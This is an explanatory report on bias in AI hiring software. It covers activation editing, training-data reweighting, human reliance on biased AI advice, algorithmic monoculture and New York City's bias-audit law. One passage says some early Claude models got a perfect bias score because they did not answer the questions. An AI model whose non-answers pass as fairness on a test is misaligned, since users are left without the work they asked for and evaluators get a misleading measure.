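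The scenarios were only about a paragraph long. Karvonen and Marks used fuller prompts, and gaps appeared despite such warnings, which ranged from a brief legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles and included one from the Anthropic study. With some combinations of model, employer and warning, the gap reached 15 percentage points.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* also found that an instruction to disregard names and sex had little effect. Women's advantage went from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change that could easily be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be up to about 0.07 points, so the instruction may have helped a little, but it left most of the preference in place. The researchers tried only one wording.

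Asking models to explain their decisions is no more reliable. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, doing so slightly increased the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in head-to-head comparisons, although some models improved. Gerszberg and colleagues found that asking for reasons made models from 2024 and earlier 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. In their tests, neither asking for reasons nor including a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion consistently reduced the bias.

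An instruction leaves the name in the prompt, where it can still affect the answer. The next method is meant to stop the model from using the information at all.

### Editing the model's internal numbers

As a language model reads, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at each of its layers. Karvonen and Marks altered these lists while the model was working. For race, the steps at each layer are:

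1. Run the model on texts about white people and texts about Black people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages *r*₁ and *r*₂.
2. Subtract *r*₂ from *r*₁. Divide each number in the result by its usual variation (its standard deviation), then scale the whole list to a length of 1. This gives *u*, the direction that separates the groups.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: *b* = ½ × (*r*₁ · *u* + *r*₂ · *u*).
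4. When the model reads a résumé, replace every list of activations *v* with *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

The quantity *v* · *u* is the position of a list along the race direction. The last step moves that position to the midpoint and changes nothing else.

For example, suppose that each list has two numbers, *r*₁ is (4, 7), *r*₂ is (1, 3), and both numbers have a standard deviation of 1. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so *u* is (0.6, 0.8). The two groups' positions are 8 and 3, and the midpoint *b* is 5.5. The model then processes the same résumé under two names.

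| | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, *v* | (5, 5) | (2, 1) |
| Position, *v* · *u* | 7 | 2 |
| Distance from the midpoint, *v* · *u* − *b* | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| Activations after the edit | (4.1, 3.8) | (4.1, 3.8) |

The edited lists are identical, so the name can no longer affect the decision through them. The edit removes the whole difference because the original lists differed only along *u*. If the second list had been (2, 2), the edit would have produced (3.62, 4.16). Its position would also be 5.5, but it would still differ from (4.1, 3.8), and that difference could carry some bias.

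Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex and applied both edits to every piece of text at every layer. They found the directions using the short scenarios from the Anthropic study, then tested the edits on real résumés. In prompts that described an employer, the four open models had racial gaps of up to 11 points, which the edits reduced to usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edits also reduced the gaps that came from college names.

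A gap of 2.5 points would still be slightly larger than the one Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo. But most of the remaining gaps were much smaller, and unlike the warnings, the same edit worked for several employers and answer formats.

The edit made some models slightly less capable. The table shows their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
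|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

A cruder edit, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit probably doesn't erase all information about race and sex. When Parasurama and Sedoc removed a gender direction from an older word embedding, a program's score for guessing an applicant's sex fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested methods for switching the gender that Llama 2 7B represented internally. A program could identify the original gender 78.1% of the time before the change and 63.3% after the best method, which also lowered accuracy in identifying a person's profession by 6.7 points. Neither test involved hiring decisions. A model can keep information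 about sex without using it, so the hiring gap is the better measure of success.

Access is a bigger obstacle. Karvonen and Marks could edit only models that they could download and run. An employer that uses GPT-4o or Claude through the supplier's service cannot access the model's activations, so the supplier would have to make the edit. The employer would then need evidence that the edit worked. A 2020 study by Raghavan and others, cited by Kitahara and Yamaguchi, found that hiring vendors often made unsubstantiated claims about reducing bias. The edit also covers only the groups for which someone has found a direction, and Karvonen and Marks did not try it for age, disability or other ethnic groups.

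### Changing the training data

Developers can also change what a program learns from. In the earlier example of an employer that had hired 20% of men but only 10% of women, the word "women's" got a weight of −0.70. Suppose the developers count each woman the employer hired 2.25 times. The women's hiring rate in the data rises to 20%, and the calculation becomes:

weight = ln[(6.75/27) / (198.25/793)] = ln(0.25 / 0.25) = 0

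Removing the penalty has not corrected the manager's mistakes in the data. If the manager rejected well-qualified women, the program will not learn from them what a good candidate looks like. It will only raise the scores of women who resemble the few the manager liked.

Tests on the same flawed records can hide such problems. Webster describes a study by Sariola and others that used data on age discrimination. The researchers equalised the groups' hiring rates before training their programs, and the programs looked unbiased. But when they corrected the biased outcomes in the test data, a gap of ten percentage points remained.

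Some developers build a fairness target into training. Webster cites a study by Kassir and others, which examined 60 such screening models built for 26 employers and covered about 400,000 candidates. The impact ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates compared with white candidates and 0.98 for women compared with men. These are good figures, though the researchers worked for the company that sold the models.

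### Correcting too far

Changing the training of a chat model can create a new bias. Gao and colleagues suspected that the later stage of training had caused newer models to prefer women and Black applicants. Wang, Shen and Thaler tested this in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) by comparing ten models before and after that stage, using candidate profiles that stated race, sex and any disability.

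The preferences for women and for Black candidates each grew to about five times their earlier size, and the penalty for disabled candidates grew to about two and a half times its earlier size. Across all the fully trained models in the study, women were 13% more likely to be chosen than men with the same profile, Black candidates were 8% more likely than white ones, and disabled candidates were 6% less likely than others.

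This is much better evidence for the training explanation than the comparison of old and new models, but it doesn't show that fairness training was responsible. Before the later stage, the models hardly responded to qualifications either, and the weight they gave to qualifications then grew to between 3.4 and 4.5 times what it had been. Relative to that weight, the preferences for women and Black candidates grew by only about 10% to 50%, and the disability penalty shrank. Much of the change may have come from the models learning to do the task at all.

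The training data may explain the difference between groups. Wang, Shen and Thaler examined the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, an open model with published training data. Examples that argued for equal treatment were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. Nobody has yet tested whether adding more examples about disability would reduce the penalty or produce another preference.

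Developers can catch over-correction by testing several groups at once for gaps in either direction. Activation editing has an advantage here because it moves both groups to the same midpoint instead of pushing one upwards.

### Equal treatment or equal selection rates

A screener can treat matched applicants equally and still select men and women at different rates, as the filter on employment gaps does. Sometimes no remedy can achieve both equal treatment and equal selection rates. Suppose a job requires a licence, and 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants have one. A screener that advances all and only the applicants with a licence has an impact ratio of 0.67.

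To advance 50 men and 50 women, the employer would have to reject ten men who have the licence and advance ten women who don't. A man and a woman with the same record could then get different results.

No rule that uses the licence can avoid this conflict. Suppose a screener ignores sex and advances a share *p* of the people with a licence and a share *q* of those without:

men's rate = 0.6*p* + 0.4*q*

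women's rate = 0.4*p* + 0.6*q*

difference = 0.2 × (*p* − *q*)

The selection rates are equal only if *p* equals *q*, that is, if the licence makes no difference. When recorded qualifications differ between groups, an employer that wants to use them cannot both treat matched applicants equally and select from each group at the same rate.

Even with a better model, people would still have to decide which of the two to give up. For example, if getting the licence depends partly on being able to afford the course, people may disagree about whether the gap is fair even when they agree on every fact about the software.

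US law limits employers' ability to offset bias by setting a lower pass mark for the group that does worse. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A résumé screener that produces a numerical score may well count as such a test.

An employer has more freedom to change the rule for everyone. Suppose several years of similar work prepare people for the job as well as the licence does, and 15 of the men and 30 of the women without a licence have that experience. If the employer accepts either the licence or the experience, 75 men and 70 women advance, and the impact ratio rises to 0.93. This helps only if the new requirement predicts how well people will do the job.

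Software can also reorder a list without changing anyone's score. Parasurama and Sedoc mention that LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters orders its results to give a certain mix of men and women. This affects whom a recruiter sees first, but the recruiter still decides whom to contact.

### A fair screener that cannot judge résumés

A screener that picks applicants at random is unbiased, but it doesn't help an employer find qualified people. A model can also score well on a fairness test by accident, without doing the task. *JobFair* notes that Anthropic's early Claude models got a perfect score for lack of bias on a standard set of questions because they were not answering them.

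Webster looked for this problem in 13 versions of eight free chat services in mid-2025. He first had them score three fictitious résumés under names that suggested different races and sexes. Grok 3 looked like one of the fairest models. For two of the three jobs, it gave the same average score to every group and to résumés with no name. He then removed the names and submitted each résumé for all three jobs, including the two it didn't fit. These are the scores out of 100 for the human resources manager job.

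| Applicant's background | GPT-4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 83 | 92 |
| Call centres and banking | 61 | 92 |
| Finance | 24 | 89 |

GPT-4o gave the applicant with the right experience a clearly higher score, while Grok 3 scored the applicants nearly the same. Across all the jobs, whether a résumé matched the job explained up to 79% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores and none of the variation in Grok's.

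Webster also wrote two résumés for a restaurant and service worker applying to be a finance director. One was well written and had no relevant experience. The other was full of finance terms in meaningless statements, such as a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. Grok 3 gave the first résumé 15 and the second 92. A version of the French chat service Le Chat gave them 10 and 89.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both résumés low scores.

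The score of 15 shows that Grok 3 did not approve everyone. It seems to have responded to business vocabulary regardless of what the words meant. That can also be unfair, because it rewards applicants who know which keywords to add.

The test used only three main résumés, and suppliers have since replaced the models, so it is a poor guide to current products. The check is still useful, though, and takes little effort. An employer can submit a few résumés for the wrong jobs and see whether the scores fall. It makes sense to repeat it after applying any remedy, since deleting text or editing activations can make a screener worse at assessing candidates while making its results look fairer.

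## Why do researchers call this bias socio-technical and not just technical?

Researchers who call this bias socio-technical mean that it arises from the software together with the people, organisations, data and rules around it. The same model can contribute to fair hiring at one employer and unfair hiring at another, because whether a tool discriminates depends only partly on the model. It also depends on who chose its training data and what it should predict, how recruiters use the output, and whether rejected applicants can contest it.

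Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) go further in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They argue that fairness belongs to social and legal systems such as employment, and that calling software fair apart from its setting is a category error. An employer can accept the first claim without the second, and the first is easier to test.

Hiring software from the company pymetrics could vary a lot from one employer to the next. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in the pymetrics database. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing those staff.

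*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But about 11% of the positions with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. The software's supplier aimed to remove bias from every model, but its method gave quite different results from job to job. Applicants also differed between jobs, and the study can't show how much of the variation came from those differences.

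### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" for people who try to build fair software. Most of their examples come from criminal courts, but each trap has a counterpart in hiring.

Designers fall into the framing trap when they test only part of the system that has to be fair. Suppose a screening tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and recruiters then interview all 50 recommended men but only 35 of the recommended women. An audit of the software alone would give an impact ratio of 1.00, but the ratio for interviews is 0.70. Selbst and colleagues make the same point about judges, who may follow a risk score for some defendants and ignore it for others.

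The portability trap is the mistake of moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold. A filter that rejects applicants with six-month employment gaps would exclude many more mothers in a country where parental leave often lasts a year. This mistake is easy to make because programmers learn to value code that works anywhere.

The formalism trap is to treat a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness. In US law, an impact ratio below 0.8 only begins an inquiry. Even if the employer shows that the test is job-related, the applicant can respond that an equally effective and less discriminatory test was available. A formula can also give the wrong weight to different mistakes. Wrongly rejecting a résumé ends the applicant's chances, whereas wrongly passing one costs the employer a little time. (Selbst and colleagues make this argument too, although one of their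 sentences seems to have the two mistakes the wrong way round.)

The ripple effect trap is forgetting that people change their behaviour in response to a new tool. Applicants fill their résumés with keywords, and recruiters may stop reading applications with low scores. Software can also shift power within a firm. Selbst and colleagues cite a study of two hospitals where new CT scanners became a resource in an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians. A personnel department could similarly use a ranking to overrule the hiring manager.

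Finally, the solutionism trap is assuming that the best answer involves technology. If few women reach the shortlist because the employer demands a degree that the job doesn't need, dropping the requirement may help more than a fairer ranking program. Selbst and colleagues suggest considering this trap first, before building anything.

The traps are useful as a checklist, but the paper has no data on how often designers fall into them or how much harm results.

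### Harms that a callback gap misses

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 papers and frameworks and sorts the harms they describe into five kinds. The hiring examples in the table are illustrations.

| Kind of harm | What happens | Example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system depicts a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way | A model describes men as leaders and women as helpers |
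| Allocative | A system withholds an opportunity or resource | A qualified applicant gets no interview |
| Quality of service | A system works less well for some groups | Interview software mishears an applicant's accent |
| Interpersonal | A system weakens people's control, privacy or relations with others | An applicant can't find out why the software rejected her, or appeal |
| Societal | Many systems together deepen inequality | Older applicants fail the same screen at firm after firm |

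A paired-résumé audit measures only allocative harm. It would miss, for example, video interview software that transcribes some applicants' speech badly. Shelby and colleagues cite research in which speech recognition programs got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

Being unable to contest a decision counts as an interpersonal harm. At pymetrics, most of the games were the same for every employer, and the company reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Someone who played badly once could have that result used in applications to other employers for almost a year.

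Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. Naming a harm also doesn't show that it occurs. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software for *Language (Technology) is Power* and found that researchers often didn't check whether the harms they named occurred. Thirty papers gave unfair allocation of jobs or other resources as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on stereotypes often mentioned résumé filtering as a possible consequence without testing any résumé filters.

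In their survey, Blodgett and colleagues also found that researchers used one term for very different problems. Some used "racial bias" to mean that Black names were close to unpleasant words in an embedding. Others used it to mean that a program rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first problem concerns how software represents people, and the second how it treats what they write. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to say which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

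This criticism is partly out of date for hiring, because many later audits compare accept-or-reject decisions. It still applies to studies that report a gap in scores without testing whether anyone would lose an interview because of it.

### Do people correct biased advice?

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. A biased model might do little harm if people noticed and corrected its biased recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this with 528 participants in the United States, recruited through the online research platform Prolific. The participants were not professional recruiters, though many had some hiring experience. Their average age was 39, and about 70% were white.

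Each participant handled up to four vacancies, drawn from eight high-status occupations, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight low-status ones, such as housekeeper and usher. For each vacancy, the participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. All the candidates were men, and their names and club memberships signalled their race. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's assigned group. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

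Participants received no advice on the first vacancy. For the others, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system, although the researchers had set them in advance. Balanced advice recommended one white and one non-white candidate. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice either copied the preference for white candidates that the researchers had measured in three real embedding models or reversed it.

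The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 9% | 14% |

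Participants showed no clear racial preference without biased advice, but when they received it, they mostly followed the software's suggestions, whichever group it favoured. For high-status jobs, the moderately biased advice favoured white candidates in about 74% of cases, and participants favoured them in 75%.

The 90% does not mean that 90% of the people chosen were white. Participants had to pick three of the four qualified candidates, so they always took two from one group and one from the other. If *p* is the chance of taking two white candidates, then:

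white selection rate = (1 + *p*) / 2

non-white selection rate = (2 − *p*) / 2

When *p* was 0.90, white candidates had a 95% chance of selection and non-white candidates had a 55% chance, which gives an impact ratio of 0.58. Under moderate bias, the rates were about 88% and 63%, and the ratio was 0.71.

The advice influenced even participants who distrusted it. When it was severely biased against white candidates for high-status jobs, participants who called it poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour those candidates. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make choices about 13% less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

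The experiment is strong evidence that people pass on the software's bias when they have little reason to reject its advice. The four candidates were about equally good, so following the advice was a sensible way to break a tie. The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow advice to choose someone worse. Participants also saw each kind of advice only once, so they had little chance to spot a pattern that a recruiter who reads hundreds of recommendations might notice.

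Professional recruiters did better in a study at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each vacancy, a program suggested 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could check the suggestions before running their own searches, or ignore them. The table shows the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted, divided by the same share for men. The first row shows what the ratio would have been if the company had simply contacted the program's top suggestions.

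| How Jobindex found the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Program alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiter alone | 0.81 |
| Recruiter and program together | 0.85 |
| – candidates from the program's list | 0.79 |
| – candidates from the recruiter's later searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters reduced the imbalance in the program's list, then reduced it further with their own searches, all without seeing names, photographs or stated gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been seeking variety, perhaps unconsciously, but the recruiters may simply have judged the CVs differently from the program.

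The advantage of combining the two is less certain than the advantage of having a recruiter at all. Recruiters chose when to check the suggestions, often based on how hard the job seemed, so the two sets of vacancies may differ. The paper also gives the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 as 0.063, which appears to belong to another comparison. The ratios cover everyone in the database, qualified or not, so a value below 1 isn't proof of discrimination.

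The setting may explain why Jobindex recruiters corrected the software while Wilson and colleagues' participants copied it. The recruiters could look for candidates the program had missed, but the participants had only five résumés. Human review is probably more useful when the reviewer has other information and time to use it.

Human review can also add bias. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier experiment in which people chose from lists that software had balanced by gender. This reduced bias in some professions, but in others people's own preferences brought it back.

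### When many employers use the same model

When many employers rely on the same or similar software, researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop everywhere.

Suppose that 20 employers each interview the top 25% of applicants. If their judgements are independent, the chance that an applicant gets no interview is:

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If all 20 employers use one model that gives each applicant the same score, the other 19 will also reject the 75% of applicants whom the first rejects.

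| How the 20 employers choose | Applicants with no interview |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.3% |
| Each with a language model picked at random | about 20% |
| All with the same scores | 75% |

The middle figure comes from a simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). Different models agreed so often that about a fifth of applicants were rejected everywhere. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case rejecting them was not an error.

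One reason for the agreement may be that the models share training components. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) showed that systems with common components can give the same people the same results.

Real applicants to pymetrics jobs also had correlated results. The software rejected about 42% of applications. If each decision had been independent and every position equally selective, about 3% of people who applied for four positions and about 0.02% of those who applied for ten would have received no recommendations. The actual figures were 10% and 4%.

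Bommasani, Bana and colleagues suggest that this correlation may be specific to centralised software, because rejections at different employers were close to independent in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. The comparison is weak, though, because that experiment used fictitious applicants designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even recruiters working independently would tend to reject some of the same people.

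The researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and each applicant passed at least 52, so none was rejected by all of them. But people don't apply for every job. In a simulation of more realistic searches, applicants needed 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if decisions had been independent.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked whether this kind of exclusion falls more heavily on some groups. They had ten open models choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the models usually preferred the rival. If each model had chosen at random, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% before the models' later training and 17.3% afterwards.

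Most of the increase seems to have come from the models getting better at recognising qualifications, and so agreeing more often on which candidate was stronger. But the later training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. In the fully trained models, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35. The models tended to favour Black and female candidates, so an audit of race and sex alone would have missed the group most at risk. The profiles were short, and an employer would rarely choose between only two people, so the rates are weak evidence about actual hiring.

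Researchers disagree about how much harm shared software does overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that employers can make worse hires as a group when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own judgement. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. The two results rest on different assumptions, so both can be right.

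*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether candidates are excluded at all when every firm ranks them in the same order. If each firm has one vacancy, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and so on, so a candidate the first firm rejects can still get a job at the fifth. This is a good objection for employers that work down a list until they fill their posts. It is weaker where software applies a fixed pass mark, as pymetrics did, because a candidate who scores below the mark is still rejected however many other candidates find jobs.

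### How decisions become training data

An employer's hiring decisions can become training data for later hiring software. If pymetrics's models influence whom an employer hires, for example, some of those people may later be among the 50 or more staff who serve as the examples of success for a new model.

Wilson and colleagues' results can illustrate how such a loop might create a penalty. Suppose an employer records the decisions that people made under moderately biased advice, when they selected about 88% of white candidates and 63% of equally qualified non-white ones. A new program that learns from those records, using the logistic method from the Amazon example, would give signs of being non-white this weight:

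weight = ln[(0.625/0.375) / (0.875/0.125)] ≈ −1.4

That would cut a candidate's odds of selection to less than a quarter. If the program had instead learned from the decisions people made without advice, the weight would have been close to zero. The records would show only that people had made the choices, so an engineer looking for the source of the bias might blame the recruiters.

Nobody has run that second step. However, Kaya and Bogers think something similar may explain why the program at Jobindex suggested fewer women. It learned from candidates' replies to recruiters who had contacted them, and until September 2021 those recruiters could see candidates' names and photographs. Hiding these details later would not have removed any preference the program had already learned, and it was not retrained during the study.

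Mistaken rejections also go uncorrected, because the records never show how well the rejected applicants would have done. One way to find out is to select some candidates with uncertain prospects for interviews, as the second screener in Li, Raymond and Bergman's study did.

### The case for algorithms

The field experiments described earlier found discrimination by real employers, which critics of hiring software sometimes overlook when they compare it with an ideal recruiter. It is hard to prove why a recruiter rejected a particular applicant, because she may not know her own motives or may hide them. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that software can make discrimination easier to detect. An investigator can examine the training data and the outcome the software was trained to predict, then change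 one detail of an application and run it again. This depends on the employer keeping those records and letting someone inspect them.

The pymetrics study supports this argument, even though its findings are critical of the software. The researchers found that each of the 939 people would have passed at least one of the 495 models. They could learn this because the models assessed everyone under identical conditions, which no researcher could ask 495 recruiters to do. But they needed the company's cooperation, and most rejected applicants have no such access.

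Software may also be easier to correct. An employer can change a program's target once and affect every later application, whereas training a thousand recruiters may change little. In the study by Li, Raymond and Bergman, two screeners built from the same firm's records had very different effects on diversity, because one scored applicants higher when its predictions about them were uncertain. This is evidence that software need not reproduce the inequality in its data.

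Someone at the employer or supplier has to choose between the two designs, which also fits the socio-technical claim. The disagreement is about where to intervene. Kleinberg and his co-authors would regulate the choices that go into the algorithm, while Selbst and colleagues would also examine the organisation around it and ask whether the algorithm should be built.

### A testable claim or a label?

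The term "socio-technical" is uninformative if it means only that society affects technology. Some versions of the idea are hard to test. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) states that social and technical components are "equally involved" in discrimination, but it's unclear what measurement could show that the shares are equal. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, nearly all of the final bias came from the software, because participants had almost none of their own.

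*Fairness Across Fields* (2026) objects to formal definitions of fairness because they hide the conditions that produce unequal results, and argues that algorithms will carry existing inequities forward as long as people frame fairness in terms of cause and effect. The first point is reasonable, and the employment-gap filter is an example of it. The second is too strong, because researchers used experiments that separate causes to learn that people follow biased advice.

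Stated more precisely, the socio-technical claim can be tested in two ways. If a model's surroundings matter, changing them should change the outcome even when the model stays the same. Karvonen and Marks provide the clearest evidence for this. The racial gaps in their models grew when the prompt described an employer, and employers write the prompt. If the model matters too, changing its recommendations should change the outcome even when the procedure stays the same, as Wilson and colleagues found.

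The claim that bias is socio-technical would be wrong for a particular employer if an audit of the model alone could predict who got interviews, whatever the recruiters did. The employer could test this by randomly assigning each vacancy to either the original or a corrected model, and to either a quick or a careful review by recruiters. Comparing each group's interview rates across the four combinations would show how much of any gap came from the model, how much came from the review, and whether fixing one made the other matter less.

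The part of the thesis about contesting decisions has the least evidence, since none of these studies measured whether appeals change who gets hired. An applicant usually sees only her own result, so it's hard for her to know whether she has anything to contest. An employer could test the effect of appeals by offering a randomly chosen half of its rejected applicants a fresh review by someone who can't see the software's score, then counting how many decisions changed in each group.

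## What do legally required bias audits measure, and do they work?

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require employers to publish the overall results of commercial hiring software, which applicants can't otherwise see. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires a yearly outcome audit of certain tools, comparing how often men and women, and applicants of different races, pass. The audit can reveal a large gap in selection rates, but not whether the tool picks good workers. Few employers have published an audit, and there is no good evidence that the law has reduced discrimination.

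### What the law covers

Local Law 144 applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion using machine learning, statistical modelling or similar methods, if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules treat software as meeting that condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

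Two employers can therefore use the same program but face different audit requirements, depending on how much weight each gives to the score. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) points out that the definition also excludes models whose weights a person set manually, even if that person meant to discriminate. On that reading, the hypothetical hand-written filter on employment gaps would need no audit, although it advanced women at only 0.78 times the men's rate.

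An employer that uses a covered tool must have it audited every year by someone with no financial stake in the company or the result. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

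The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although it may then face legal action under other discrimination laws.

### How auditors calculate the ratio

If the tool sorts applicants into those who advance and those who don't, the auditor calculates the impact ratio from selection rates, as in the earlier examples. If the tool gives scores, the auditor first finds the median, the middle score of everyone in the data, and then compares the shares of each group above it:

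impact ratio = share of the group above the median / highest share for any group

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The auditor can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

The median doesn't depend on any employer's cut-off, which makes it convenient but also means it may not reflect how an employer uses the scores. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the men's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher.

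| Who advances (illustration) | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above the median | 55% | 45% | 0.82 |
| The top 10% | 12.2% | 7.8% | 0.64 |
| The top 2% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.54 |

An audit of this tool would report 0.82, but an employer that interviews five people out of 250 would interview women at about half the men's rate.

### Why 0.8 is only a rule of thumb

Readers usually judge these ratios by the 0.8 threshold, known as the four-fifths rule. It comes from federal guidelines issued in 1978, and the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Its main weakness is that it ignores the number of applicants.

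Suppose a tool selects 30 of 200 women (15%) and 60 of 300 men (20%). The impact ratio is 0.75, below the threshold. To see whether chance could explain the gap, an auditor can divide it by the amount of variation that chance would normally produce:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together, in this case 90 of 500, or 18%. The result is:

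*z* = 0.05 / √[0.18 × 0.82 × (1/300 + 1/200)] ≈ 1.4

The value is below 1.96, the threshold for statistical significance, so this gap could easily be due to chance. If the tool had selected two more women, the ratio would have been 0.80.

Suppose that 10,000 women and 10,000 men apply to a large employer, and the tool selects 17% of the women and 20% of the men. The ratio is 0.85, which passes, but *z* is about 5.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the tool had selected women at the men's rate, 300 more would have advanced.

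| Example | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 30 of 200 | 60 of 300 | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| Large employer | 1,700 of 10,000 | 2,000 of 10,000 | 0.85 | 5.5 |

Some analysts find disparate impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. Neither example would meet that standard, even though the second employer's gap is almost certainly real. Publishing the ratio, the number of applicants and the margin of error together would be more informative.

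### Few employers have published an audit

Five months after the law took effect, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reported on a search by 155 students, who looked for the required documents as job seekers would. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice about using such a tool.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have sent their notices by email. An employer may also have decided that its recruiters gave the software too little weight for the law to apply, and outsiders have no way to check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the public cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that is exempt.

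Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. One violation lasting a whole year would cost at most $547,500, while a published audit with a low ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

Interviews with people who worked under the law support this. Groves and colleagues spoke to 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. This conclusion rests on informed opinion, not a count of companies, and some of the auditors they approached declined to take part. The interviewees also said it was very hard to get data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who should count as a legitimate auditor.

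A longer search found more audits, but still few. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 44 reports covering 116 separate audits by November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year.

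### What the published audits contain

The audit reports that Wright and colleagues studied contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These results are compatible because an audit contains many ratios. If 4% of 386 ratios are low, that is about 15, enough for each of the 13 distinct reports in Wright and colleagues' study to have one.

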